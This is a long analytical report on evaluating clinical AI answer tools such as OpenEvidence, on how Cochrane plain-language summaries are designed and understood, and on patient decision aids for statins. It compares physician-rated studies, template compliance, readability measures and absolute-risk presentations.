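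Nature Medicine's reviewers saw serious problems with this comparison, and the journal published their reviews with the final paper as *Peer Review File* (2026). An OpenAI model had graded the answers to OpenAI's benchmark, and another OpenAI model was among those tested. Both sets of questions were public, so the general models might have been trained on the answers. No physician had judged any of the answers.

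The NYU team then replaced the single AI grader with a panel of three and added 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written it. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and Expert AI 3.17. Google's automatic search summary, included for comparison, got 3.27. All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. But they didn't flag significantly more harmful content or invented facts in any one system, and OpenEvidence scored particularly low on clarity (2.84), so part of the gap may come from how the answers read.

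Both companies objected when the paper appeared in June 2026. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology, and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company claimed it had refused them access to its software, which they had wanted for a competing in-house product. Oermann, the senior author, replied that the researchers had disclosed their interests as the journal required. UpToDate objected to the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for a right answer.

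The complaint that models had seen the questions in training is fair for MedQA and HealthBench. Earlier exposure can't explain the result on the 100 hospital questions, which weren't public. But the researchers released only examples of those questions, so nobody outside the team can check whether the selection was fair.

Three days after publication, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) was the result, a preprint that no journal had reviewed when Palmer described it. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties without knowing the source of either answer. On each of five criteria, they chose the better answer or called the two equal. Across 620 questions and 1,156 comparisons, OpenEvidence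 came first on all five criteria.

Feng and colleagues measured this by the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence's win difference was 24.7 points for accuracy (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8) and 38.8 points for the quality of its sources. For accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 was at minus 21.1. Against GPT-5.5 alone, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and the other 40% were ties.

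| | NYU's hospital questions | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | 100 that clinicians typed into a hospital's version of GPT | 620 that physicians typed into OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Scored each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | Compared two answers side by side |
| Clinical tools tested | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
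| Higher rated | The general models | OpenEvidence |

None of Feng's team works for OpenEvidence. The team decided in advance how to analyse the data, and has published the questions, answers and ratings. But the company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the graders. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2 per cent of them finished the survey. Two members of the team, Vishal Patel and Anupam Jena, also led the JAMA study of OpenEvidence's users.

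The most obvious explanation for the conflict is the source of the questions (first row of the table). General models like GPT did better on questions from GPT's users, and OpenEvidence did better on questions from its own users. According to Oermann, the NYU questions tended to be short, while those in Feng's study were far longer. Clinicians may also have learned which kinds of question each tool handles well. The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led when Feng's physicians compared answers to HealthBench questions, though by a smaller margin (14.1 points for accuracy).

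Neither study shows how often the answers were right. Feng's graders typically took about two minutes to compare two answers on all five criteria. That is too little time to look up the facts, so "more accurate" meant more accurate as far as a specialist could tell from reading. The longer answer also tended to do better, and GPT-5.5's was usually the shorter one.

A third test used NOHARM, a benchmark that the research network ARISE built from more than 1,000 questions drawn from real requests for a specialist's advice. ARISE rated how much harm each plausible response could do. Palmer reports, from a July 2026 preprint, that four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9 to 5.4 per cent of cases, and general models in 8.9 to 24.6 per cent. The differences among the four clinical tools were small enough to be due to chance. Most often, the error was leaving out something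 critical.

The severe error rate of one in 19 to 34 cases can't be applied to all 271 million queries, because doctors wrote these cases up for a specialist because they were hard, while many everyday questions are as simple as a drug's dose. The harm results are still the best argument for the clinical tools, since a doctor can put up with an unclear answer more easily than with one that omits a vital step. Expert AI wasn't in this test, so its only independent result here is the poor one from NYU.

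MedQA, at least, can no longer separate the leading systems. OpenEvidence's newest model answered all 660 questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5 missed two, scoring 99.7 per cent. Nadler had told Palmer that he would refuse researchers access for multiple-choice benchmarks, but OpenEvidence later published its own MedQA score. It sensibly cautioned that such benchmarks test a model without the doctor.

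### What happens to patients?

Testing the doctor and the tool together gives less dramatic results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work with a language model or with conventional resources only. Those with the model didn't reason significantly better. In a newer randomised trial within the ARISE study, physicians handled the safety cases better with GPT-5.4 than without it, but they gained less than they could have because they often ignored its good advice. Izcovich's doctors in Buenos Aires also didn't follow some of the advice they received, although a colleague had written it.

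These trials used written cases, so they couldn't show an effect on patients' health. A registered study of OpenEvidence among residents is closer to clinical practice. Veeva's *OpenEvidence safety and comparative efficacy of four LLMs in clinical practice* describes how specialists will rate the tool's output and note any threat to patient safety. Like the trials, the study measures decisions, and its primary outcomes include how appropriate the residents' decisions were on a 10-point scale (Syfrah, 2025).

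The 11 early studies add little on this point. OpenEvidence did best where a clear guideline existed and less consistently in complex cases, and it often confirmed what the doctor had already decided. Confirmation can be useful to a nervous resident, but it won't change what happens to the patient. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested how urgently the tool would have patients seen. In an earlier benchmark, ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, had underrated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of true emergencies. OpenEvidence's mistakes, as the title indicates, tended towards caution, which leads to unnecessary hospital visits.

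Spichak quotes two experts who disagree about how much the missing evidence matters. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT thinks there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, regards them as reference works and doubts that anyone expects a reference work to improve patients' health. He has a point, since UpToDate's effect on patients is also unproven after more than 30 years. But an UpToDate topic doesn't say what to do for an individual patient. Many doctors describe their patients to OpenEvidence and ask it exactly that, so it seems reasonable to ask for more evidence.

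Nadler has proposed comparing hospitals that happened to adopt different tools. This would run into the same difficulty as the UpToDate mortality studies, because hospitals that choose different tools differ in other ways. In a randomised trial, doctors in the control group could use OpenEvidence on their phones, since any American clinician can sign up for free. A hospital about to build the tool into its patient records could still switch it on for randomly chosen wards first, which would at least test the effect of easier access.

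### Cochrane's new place, and a grade for every answer

OpenEvidence now searches Cochrane reviews. Cochrane has announced that its publisher, Wiley, will license the full database of reviews to the company, along with Cochrane Clinical Answers and more than 400 medical journals and books. This could bring the reviews' findings to many more doctors while a patient is waiting, because the software searches for them and the doctors no longer have to guess whether a review fits their question.

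Cochrane gives up some control in return. Its reviewers choose "probably" or "may" to match the certainty of the evidence, and a model that rewrites the sentence in plainer English could easily lose the distinction. The model might also cite a review along with two of the trials it includes, making the same evidence look like three sources that agree. Cochrane's announcement includes no rule for how OpenEvidence should treat a review when its search is old or a newer trial contradicts it.

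In July 2026, OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, which uses a language model to give each answer a letter grade based on factors such as study design and the strength of the results. It is meant to help clinicians judge how far to trust the answer and its citations. EvidenceGrade serves a different purpose from GRADE, despite the similar name.

A GRADE rating covers all the evidence on one outcome, whereas EvidenceGrade can use only what the software retrieved. If the search found one trial that showed a benefit but missed three that showed none, the answer could still get a good letter grade.

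The other difference is that a single letter for the whole answer can't show how certainty varies between results, as it does in the ear infection review. Käypä hoito's single "A" had the same limitation. A system that rewards study design and strength of results might also give its highest grade to the review's one-in-seven result, which comes from one small randomised trial and which Cochrane rated as only moderate certainty.

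An approximate grade may still be better than none, as long as doctors don't mistake it for a GRADE rating. OpenEvidence could fairly easily check how accurate its letter grades are by comparing them with the human ratings in the thousands of Cochrane reviews it now has.

### A signed page or a generated answer?

The strongest practical argument for generated answers is that they fit the patient. A doctor can enter the child's age, allergy and other illnesses and get a reply about that combination, whereas with an UpToDate topic she would have to piece together several sections herself. A tool that nearly always replies also removes the doubt about whether an answer exists. But a fluent reply to a question nobody has studied may look much like one based on 13 trials.

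Edited pages make it easier to investigate a mistake. A hospital can find out who wrote a BMJ Best Practice topic, when the editors last updated it and what it recommended. OpenEvidence's software changes often, and Feng and colleagues could give only a date, not a version number, for the one they tested. Unless the doctor saved the answer, investigators may not be able to reproduce it. Generated answers are also harder to audit. They have no author or review date to check, so auditors have to judge the content itself, and do so again after each new version.

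Expert AI looks like a reasonable compromise, because a doctor can go from the answer to a signed topic. Its poor scores in the NYU test are a reason for caution, though 100 questions are too few to justify rejecting it. For now, generated answers seem most useful for finding relevant evidence quickly, and edited pages for confirming a drug, a dose or a decision not to treat before acting on it. Rodman divides the work differently, using OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as doses and a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

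Hospitals have so far had little say in doctors' use of these tools. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that doctors often bypass the IT departments that would normally vet such tools, and that the US FDA has signalled looser oversight of some decision support software. By contrast, Avvenire reports that OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2026 and cited the EU's AI Act as the reason.

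### Who pays for the answers

Drug and device companies pay for OpenEvidence through advertising, as Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) describes. Avvenire reports that the company expects $400 million to $500 million from advertisers this year. That is between $570 and $710 per clinician active in June, in the same range as what a clinician would pay for a personal subscription to UpToDate.

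These sources contain no evidence that advertisers influence the answers. But the 2014 audit's standard, no commercial support for content, is harder to apply here, because an advertiser who buys space beside an answer on heart failure hasn't paid for its content but still gives the company a financial reason to keep them happy. Outsiders could look for bias by asking about conditions where a cheap old drug works as well as an expensive new one, and counting how often the answer favours the advertised drug. Readers of BMJ Best Practice can already check a fixed page for this kind of bias.

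Some of the praise for OpenEvidence comes from organisations with a stake in it. The Mayo Clinic is an investor, and a Mayo study that found the tool accurate used only five cases.

### Can doctors tell when the answer is wrong?

OpenEvidence defends its quality mainly by pointing out that doctors keep using it. Some physicians in the ARISE trial could choose any tool they liked, and OpenEvidence (2026) announced in a press release that they had picked its product more often than all other AI chatbots combined. The company argues that a physician "knows within a handful of queries" whether an AI is good enough for medicine. The Toronto and Mayo Clinic trials make this doubtful, because clinicians' confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right.

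Nadler describes a more careful process, in which doctors start with questions they can already answer and move on once they trust the tool. But those first questions come from the doctor's own field. A surgeon may correctly conclude that OpenEvidence is reliable on hernias and still know little about how reliable it is on a patient's diabetes, and most surgeons' queries are about topics outside their field. Doctors could check an answer by opening the cited paper, but few will have time, since they chose the tool for its speed.

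The risk may be greatest for doctors in training. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month, compared with 29.9 from those with 20 years or more. The Swiss blog post *OpenEvidence* (2026) summarises a JAMA editorial on whether ready-made syntheses help young doctors learn or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning. Avvenire similarly argues that a trainee who gets the summary before learning to construct one will decide faster but may not notice when the summary is wrong.

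This worry has not been confirmed, and people could have raised it about UpToDate when residents adopted it. It applies more strongly to generated answers, because a resident who looks up a dose in UpToDate also passes the section on diagnosis and the warning about an alternative drug, while a generated answer contains only what she asked for. Teaching hospitals could test whether this matters by having some residents write down their own plan before they see the answer, then comparing how well each group manages later cases without the tool.

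## How is a plain-language summary designed, and do readers understand it?

Cochrane has had a common template for its plain-language summaries since January 2022. In a 2025 trial, readers answered nearly nine in ten questions about such summaries correctly, but they were confident readers of English, and most questions weren't about how well the treatment worked. Many published summaries leave out parts of the template, most often the limits of the evidence.

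### The template, part by part

The template comes from *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022). Cochrane had hired three writers to improve its summaries, and they drew on more than 160 summaries they had written and on feedback from over 450 volunteers. A summary should be 400 to 850 words, including the title, and make sense to someone who hasn't read the review. The right-hand column below illustrates the template using the sore throat review, but Cochrane did not write the text.

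| Part | What the writer puts there | Sore throat example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The review's question in everyday words | Do antibiotics help people with a sore throat? |
| Key messages | Two or three main points, including harms | Antibiotics probably reduce the number of people who still have a sore throat on day three. The studies reported unwanted effects too poorly for us to give a figure. |
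| Background, under a heading written for the topic | What the condition is and how doctors treat it | What is a sore throat? |
| What did we want to find out? | The treatments and outcomes of interest | Whether antibiotics work better than a placebo or no treatment |
| What did we do? | The methods, very briefly | We searched for studies, combined their results and rated our confidence in them. |
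| What did we find? | The size of the evidence base, then the main results | 29 studies with 15,337 cases. On day three, about 39 in 100 people on antibiotics still had a sore throat, compared with 56 in 100 without. |
| What are the limitations of the evidence? | The main reasons for doubt | Most of the studies date from the 1950s, and few separated bacterial from viral infections. |
| How up to date is this evidence? | The month and year of the search | April 2021 |

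The key messages come first because some people will read nothing else, so writers must explain any technical term there, even if they explain it again later. They must also mention harms, or say that the studies didn't report any. They must not recommend for or against a treatment.

The last key message normally says what research should come next, which is of little use to a patient with a choice to make. In one example from the guidance, about tube feeding for people with severe dementia, a family learns that tube feeding may not lengthen life, that it probably raises the risk of pressure sores, and that no studies looked at quality of life. Those points bear on the family's decision, but the call for more and better studies doesn't help them make it.

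Writers are not allowed to use confidence intervals, or phrases such as "low-certainty evidence", which readers told Cochrane they found hard to understand. They should give results as numbers where possible, usually as counts of people. For example, of every 100 people who try to stop smoking with nicotine e-cigarettes, 10 might succeed, compared with 6 of every 100 who use nicotine replacement therapy and 4 of every 100 who have behavioural support or no support.

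The ban on confidence intervals seems to apply to the notation more than the content. In a model sentence on fertility treatment, a solution used in embryo transfer raises the chance of a live birth from 33 per cent to "between 37% and 44%". This range looks like a confidence interval without the name, and a lay reader can follow it easily. More summaries could give ranges like this.

Cochrane published the sore throat review a month before the template. The review's published summary is shorter than the 400 to 700 words that Cochrane (2017) had already recommended. It also omits the size of the benefit, which the new guidance tells writers to include.

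### How "probably" gets its meaning

Cochrane's standard phrases combine the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence. They come from the GRADE group's informative statements, which Santesso and colleagues published in 2020. A writer first judges how large the effect is, then looks up the verb and adds the "probably" or "may" that matches the certainty. The table shows the wording for one outcome from the sore throat review, the number of people who still have a sore throat on day three.

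| Size of effect | High certainty | Moderate certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Antibiotics cause a large reduction in the number | Antibiotics probably cause a large reduction in the number | Antibiotics may cause a large reduction in the number |
| Moderate | Antibiotics reduce the number | Antibiotics probably reduce the number | Antibiotics may reduce the number |
| Small but important | Antibiotics reduce the number slightly | Antibiotics probably reduce the number slightly | Antibiotics may reduce the number slightly |
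| Trivial or none | Antibiotics make little to no difference to the number | Antibiotics probably make little to no difference to the number | Antibiotics may make little to no difference to the number |

If the certainty is very low, the writer can say "we do not know if antibiotics have an effect", whatever the estimate.

Here the certainty is moderate, and the published summary's "probably reduced" is the middle phrase in the second row. The certainty rating determines the column, but the writer has to judge which row applies, because the guidance has no figures for where a moderate effect ends and a large one begins. One writer might call 17 fewer people in 100 a large effect and another a moderate one, and a patient who sees only the words can't tell which standard the writer used. This is a good reason to print the numbers as well.

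The phrases also vary between publications. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* has a version of the table that allows "likely" in place of "probably", and "does not reduce" in place of "results in little to no difference". "Does not reduce" could mislead, as in the abstract on children's ear infections, because most people would take it to mean no effect at all. The guidance for plain-language summaries has only "little to no difference", which is better.

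Translation is a bigger problem. Pitcher and colleagues acknowledge that "probably" has no unique equivalent in Chinese and that translators can render "may" in at least three ways in French. Most readers of Cochrane's plain-language summaries see these phrases only in translation, where the difference between moderate and low certainty may be lost. As a second safeguard, the template's limitations section should tell readers in ordinary sentences how confident the reviewers are and why.

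### Do published summaries follow the template?

Writers get that section wrong more often than any other. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) examined 18 of the newest Cochrane reviews of treatments in December 2024, almost three years after the template appeared. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group each checked every published summary against ten criteria based on the guidance, giving 36 assessments.

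| Criterion | Assessments in which the published summary met it |
|---|---|
| Gives the date of the evidence | 100% |
| Introduces the topic and aims | 94% |
| Follows the template's headings | 83% |
| Satisfactory key messages | 69% |
| Descriptive title | 67% |
| Summarises the results sufficiently | 61% |
| Everyday language without jargon | 61% |
| Describes the limitations sufficiently | 36% |

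Writers did well on the parts that need little judgement, such as the search date, and worst at explaining why the evidence might be wrong. If a summary uses "probably" in its results but doesn't adequately explain the limitations, readers get a hint that the results are uncertain but don't learn why.

The audit is small, and both assessors co-authored a study that set out to show that ChatGPT could do as well as human writers. But they didn't know who had written each summary, so they couldn't deliberately mark down the human-written ones.

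Part of the difficulty may be that review authors, who are specialists, often write the summaries themselves. Cochrane has considered alternatives, such as having trained editors check the summaries or having an editor, a consumer representative or a professional writer write them. The editor in chief backed an earlier template, from a Cochrane Norway pilot, as the agreed standard, but for unknown reasons it never became official.

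Hiring professional writers to draft the summaries wouldn't be expensive. The three that Cochrane hired needed about five hours to get to know a review and draft its summary. At that rate, the 280 reviews Cochrane published in 2024 would take about 1,400 hours, somewhat less than one full-time job, not counting checking and revision.

### What readers took in

In the trial mentioned at the start of this section, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*) randomised 465 adults to read summaries of three Cochrane reviews, either the published versions or versions that ChatGPT had drafted and people had corrected. The 225 people who read the published summaries and completed the trial got 89.0 per cent of the questions right.

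According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Which works better* (2025), readers answered ten four-option multiple-choice questions on each summary. Four questions were about the topic, aims and methods, and three were about the results (benefits, harms and the size of the evidence base). Two were about limitations and certainty, and one was about the date.

The high average therefore doesn't show that readers understood how certain the evidence was. Someone who got the certainty question wrong on all three summaries and everything else right would have scored 90 per cent. The trial also had no group that answered without reading a summary, so it can't show how much people learned from the text and how much they already knew or guessed.

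The readers weren't typical either. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and had to rate their own English reading at 7 out of 10 or higher. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who spent less than ten minutes on a summary and its questions. A patient who glances at the key messages on a phone will probably take in less.

People who read poorly have the most to gain from plain language, but this trial excluded many of them. Some may do better with another format. ISRCTN's *Helping people understand health research* describes a second trial in the same series, which compares AI-assisted podcasts with the written summaries, partly for people who have difficulty reading.

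### Easy to score, hard to understand

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that testing readers takes time and money, so many researchers score the text automatically instead. A readability formula estimates the schooling a reader needs. Pitcher and colleagues suggest aiming for a reading age of about 11 in the UK, where 84 per cent of people read at that level or above. *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries* (Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan, 2025) reports that Cochrane's summaries are often too hard for the general public by this kind of measure.

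The two best-known readability formulas, Flesch Reading Ease and the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, use only the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. Cochrane's training slides also advise writers to use words of no more than three syllables. "Antibiotics" has five, and a summary of the sore throat review has to use it. Most adults know the word, but both formulas count it as difficult. They also don't measure accuracy, so a short sentence that gets the benefit wrong would score very well.

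The formulas can also give different reading levels for the same text. The published summaries in the trial by Devane and colleagues averaged 8.4 on Flesch-Kincaid, the level of an American 13- or 14-year-old. They averaged 50 on Reading Ease, where higher is easier, and a score of 50 is suitable for college students on the scale in Ágústsdóttir and colleagues' paper.

The AI-assisted summaries were much easier on that second measure (an average of 63, up 13 points), but their readers did no better on the questions (88.9 per cent). These people already read well, and less confident readers might have benefited. In *Towards Understanding LLM-Generated Biomedical Lay Summaries*, Salvi, Panigrahi and colleagues also found that automatic measures don't always agree with human judgements.

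Readers' own ratings of a summary are no better a guide to whether they understood it. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people without medical training to rate summaries on nine qualities, including simplicity and coherence, and tested their comprehension. The ratings were practically unrelated to the test scores (no correlation was stronger than 0.08).

### When a language model writes the summary

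Several studies of AI-written summaries measured only what people thought of the text. In the study by Ágústsdóttir and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o wrote new summaries of the 18 reviews from their abstracts, and nobody corrected them. Two Cochrane editors and 11 laypeople found through personal networks and social media gave these summaries a median of 10 out of 10 for readability, compared with 8 for the published, human-written ones. They would have submitted 64 per cent of the ChatGPT summaries and 36 per cent of the human-written ones.

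ChatGPT also met more of the template's criteria, including the one on limitations (64 per cent of assessments, against 36 per cent). This is less surprising given that the researchers based their instructions to ChatGPT on the same guidance as the checklist. They also rejected several early versions of the instructions because ChatGPT left things out, made things up or changed the meaning. Still, a model that reliably follows a template is useful, because many human authors don't.

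None of this tests whether readers understood the summaries. Guo, Sohn and Leroy (2025) tested comprehension in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* According to Chan and colleagues, readers gave the AI-written and human-written summaries similar ratings but understood the human-written ones better, a difference that ratings alone would not have shown.

In the trial by Devane and colleagues, by contrast, comprehension was almost exactly equal. The difference was 0.03 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points either way, far inside the 10 points that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. But experts had revised these drafts for up to three rounds, and a member of the public had then reviewed them. The team corrected the numerical errors found in these checks before anyone in the trial saw the text.

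The trial therefore supports having a model write the first draft and people check it. It had no group that read unchecked drafts, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed. An early feasibility study, *The use of a large language models to create plain language summaries*, gives some idea of the errors an unchecked draft can contain. Of ten AI-written summaries, three reported the results accurately, four had minor errors, and three had major errors because they gave the wrong total number of participants. Newer models probably do better, but a reader couldn't spot a wrong total without the review at hand.

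It is also unclear whether using a model saves much work. Devane and colleagues didn't measure the time, and three rounds of expert review could easily take as long as the five hours a professional writer needs for a draft.

Readers in the trial couldn't tell the two kinds of summary apart. They attributed 56 per cent of the AI-assisted summaries and 55 per cent of the human-written ones to an AI system with human review. They trusted both kinds about equally, rating each just under 4 out of 5.

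A model can also tailor a summary to one reader, whereas Cochrane publishes a single summary for all readers. Chan and colleagues tested this with the same 50 people. Each first read three published Cochrane summaries. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on the abstract and their questions. Average comprehension scores were 9.83 with the personal summaries and 9.03 with Cochrane's, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people scored higher with the personal summaries and 13 scored lower.

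The personal text may not be what helped. Readers had already discussed the topic with the chatbot, so they had spent more time on the topic and had more information. Everyone also read the Cochrane summaries first, and may have got better at the test with practice. Of the 83 people who finished the first stage, only 50 finished the last, and those who dropped out may have liked the exercise less. Chan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They looked for signs of gradual learning and found no consistent trend.

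Personal summaries also contained more unsupported claims. In a separate test, when GPT-5.2 had no information about the reader, the source abstract supported 97.6 per cent of the claims that simplified the findings. This fell to 92.3 per cent when the model had information that included a first-person story about the reader's background, so the share of unsupported claims roughly tripled. Another run of GPT-5.2 judged the claims, using a method that medical annotators had validated. For a patient, a slightly clearer summary may not be worth the extra unsupported claims.

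### From understanding to use

A person can fully understand a summary without acting on it. Participants in the trial by Devane and colleagues rated whether they would use the information to make health decisions, but this was only one of five statements in the trust score, and it measured what they intended to do, not what they went on to do. They were also volunteers on a website, and most presumably had no such decision to make. Chan and colleagues didn't follow their readers' decisions either.

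The written summaries that changed doctors' decisions in the Buenos Aires trial included a recommendation and details of the patient. Cochrane keeps both out of its summaries, so we shouldn't expect the same effect from a general account that leaves the conclusion to the reader. The restriction is reasonable because Cochrane's reviewers don't know what an individual patient values or can afford. But a patient who reads that antibiotics probably help but can cause diarrhoea still has to weigh the benefit against the harm alone.

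Policymakers and health service managers have a similar problem on a larger scale. Cochrane counts policymakers among the readers of its reviews, but each review has only one plain-language summary for everybody. For example, according to one of the model key messages, air-filled beds may be better than foam for healing pressure ulcers "but may cost more". A manager choosing beds for patients at risk of ulcers would need to know how much more, for how many patients, and whether the studies took place in hospitals like hers. A summary of findings table would give her the size and certainty of the effect, but usually not the local costs.

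Researchers in the GRADE group have developed and tested short summaries of findings for health professionals, and contributed to versions for policymakers and patients. *Developing and evaluating communication strategies to support informed decisions and practice* describes DECIDE, a later project they set up because it was still unclear how best to present recommendations to any of these groups. Testing whether readers understand a summary is easier than testing whether it changes policy. To test its effect on policy, researchers would have to give the summary to some of the committees about to decide on a question, withhold it from others, and compare their decisions. This would be difficult because few committees face the same question at the same time, and budgets, politics and many other things also influence what they decide.

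## How is a decision aid designed, and what does it change?

A decision aid is meant to help a patient weigh benefits against harms, which a plain-language summary leaves her to do alone. In trials, people who used one knew more about their options, judged the chances more accurately, and probably made choices that fitted their values better. Researchers haven't shown that these people were any healthier afterwards, and few aids have stayed in use once the trials ended.

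### When there is a real choice

Decision aids suit choices for which a panel would make a conditional recommendation, where reasonable people with the same facts would choose differently. They are the wrong format when one option is better for nearly everyone, such as antibiotics for bacterial meningitis, because a strong recommendation gets the patient to the same answer faster. They are also the wrong format when the patient's opinion would add nothing. In *Creating a Conversation*, Montori, Breslin and colleagues (2007) give the example of the thread a surgeon uses to close the bowel after removing an appendix. They call this a technical decision because patients would hardly notice the difference between the options.

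Statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, are a less obvious case. Before designing an aid for people with diabetes, Montori's team at the Mayo Clinic sent observers to appointments. Doctors told patients their cholesterol level and the target, then wrote a prescription. The observers reported no examples of a doctor presenting the statin as a choice, and one wrote that patients "had to be on statins". But many patients never fill the prescription or soon stop taking the tablets, so they make the choice without their doctor.

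The doctor's framing partly determines whether the decision is technical. A patient can't contribute much to a discussion of cholesterol targets, but she can say whether a lower chance of a heart attack is worth taking a daily tablet. The question about the tablet also had better evidence behind it. The team found high-quality evidence that statins lower cardiovascular risk, but only very low-quality evidence for treating patients to a specific cholesterol target.

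Even strong guidance can leave the patient a choice. Under the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026), according to EBSCO, doctors can reasonably offer a statin at a ten-year risk of 3 to under 5 per cent and should recommend one at 5 to under 10 per cent, in both cases after a discussion with the patient. Doctors and patients can base that discussion on a decision aid.

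### What an aid must contain

Early trials showed that decision aids could change what patients chose. For example, fewer women had a hysterectomy once they knew about the alternatives to surgery. Such changes were welcome if the aid was fair, but a company could use the same format to sell a treatment. Researchers set up the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration in 2003 partly because of this risk. Its first checklist had 74 items, and users found it hard to apply (Stacey and Volk, 2021, *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*).

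*Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest revision of the standards, on which 202 people from 26 countries voted. A document must meet seven qualifying criteria to count as a decision aid. Ten essential criteria are meant to prevent biased decisions, and three of these apply only to screening. Another 54 criteria are "enhancing", or optional. The table matches the usual design steps to the criteria listed in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025).

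| Design step | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what users need | Describe how users took part in the design | Study users' goals and needs for this decision |
| Set out the choice | State the decision, the audience and the options, including "wait and see" | Describe what happens without treatment |
| Present benefits and harms | Describe both, in a balanced way | Give the chances in numbers, with the same denominator for every option |
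| Help people weigh them | Ask what matters most, or describe what each outcome is like to live with | Include an explicit exercise for this |
| Test with users | Nothing beyond the first row | Observe people using the aid, and check that those with low health literacy understand it |
| Date and source the evidence | Give citations, publication date, funding and update policy | Rate the quality of the evidence, for example with GRADE |

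A decision aid can meet every required criterion without including any numbers. This makes some sense, because reliable estimates don't exist for every choice. The voters also changed describing the uncertainty around a probability from essential to optional, which is harder to understand. They rejected a proposal that aids should carry an expiry date, so the Australian sore throat aid breaks no explicit rule by leaving out the age of the trials.

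Many decision aids don't meet the seven essential criteria that apply to every aid. *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, a recent survey of 51 aids, reports that 47 per cent met all seven. Nearly all (96 per cent) were balanced, but only 67 per cent had an update policy and 76 per cent named their source of funding.

### How Statin Choice became one page

The Mayo team's aid, Statin Choice, began as a website. Most of the patients and clinicians the team consulted wanted something electronic that would be easy to update and tailor to each user. But clinicians who saw a draft online assumed that patients would use it at home, while patients printed it out to show their families. Patients would then have had to raise their questions with the doctor themselves, which the team thought many wouldn't feel comfortable doing. Both groups thought a booklet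 would take too long to use during a visit. After several more attempts, the team had a single page that doctors were willing to use with the patient in the room.

The page shows the patient's risk, what she already does to reduce it, the risk with and without a statin, and the drug's drawbacks. It ends with a question about whether she is ready to decide or would rather wait. The page is so short that it leaves a lot out, which Montori and colleagues came to see as an advantage because the doctor and patient had to talk to fill the gaps. Patients could read the details later in a booklet.

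The team avoided relative risk reductions, which can make a drug look better than it is, and phrases like "your risk of heart attacks", reasoning that any one person either will or won't have one. Instead, the patient imagines a room of 100 people like her over ten years, drawn as rows of faces, though nobody can tell her which face is hers. Green faces wouldn't have a heart attack even without the statin, yellow faces avoid one because of it, and red faces have one despite taking it. The team left side effects out of the drawing because readers might think that a person with muscle aches couldn't also have a heart attack.

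### Two patients, one relative effect

NICE's *Should I take a statin?*, a 12-page decision aid from 2023, uses the same three groups of people. It covers people who don't have heart disease and haven't had a stroke. The doctor estimates the patient's ten-year risk with QRISK, a calculator that uses age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other details. The patient then finds the diagram nearest to her score.

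NICE doesn't print the relative effect in the aid, but we can work it out from the eight diagrams. Only a risk ratio of about 0.635 reproduces all of them after rounding, so a statin lowers the risk by a little over a third. For a patient with a risk of 10 per cent and another with a risk of 30 per cent, the sums are:

- Lower risk: 10 in 100 × 0.635 = about 6 in 100
- Higher risk: 30 in 100 × 0.635 = about 19 in 100

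A one-page aid in the style of Statin Choice could then show each patient one column of this table.

| Out of 100 people like you who take a statin | Risk of 10% | Risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Would not have had heart disease or a stroke in ten years anyway | 90 | 70 |
| Avoid heart disease or a stroke because of the statin | 4 | 11 |
| Have heart disease or a stroke despite the statin | 6 | 19 |
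| Get muscle pain because of the statin | 2 | 2 |
| Get type 2 diabetes because of the statin | 1 | 1 |

Doctors would have to treat about 27 people like the first patient for ten years for one to benefit, compared with nine like the second. The first patient could reasonably refuse if she dislikes taking tablets, and someone else with the same risk could reasonably accept because her father died of a stroke. The second patient can refuse too, but she would give up about three times the chance of benefiting.

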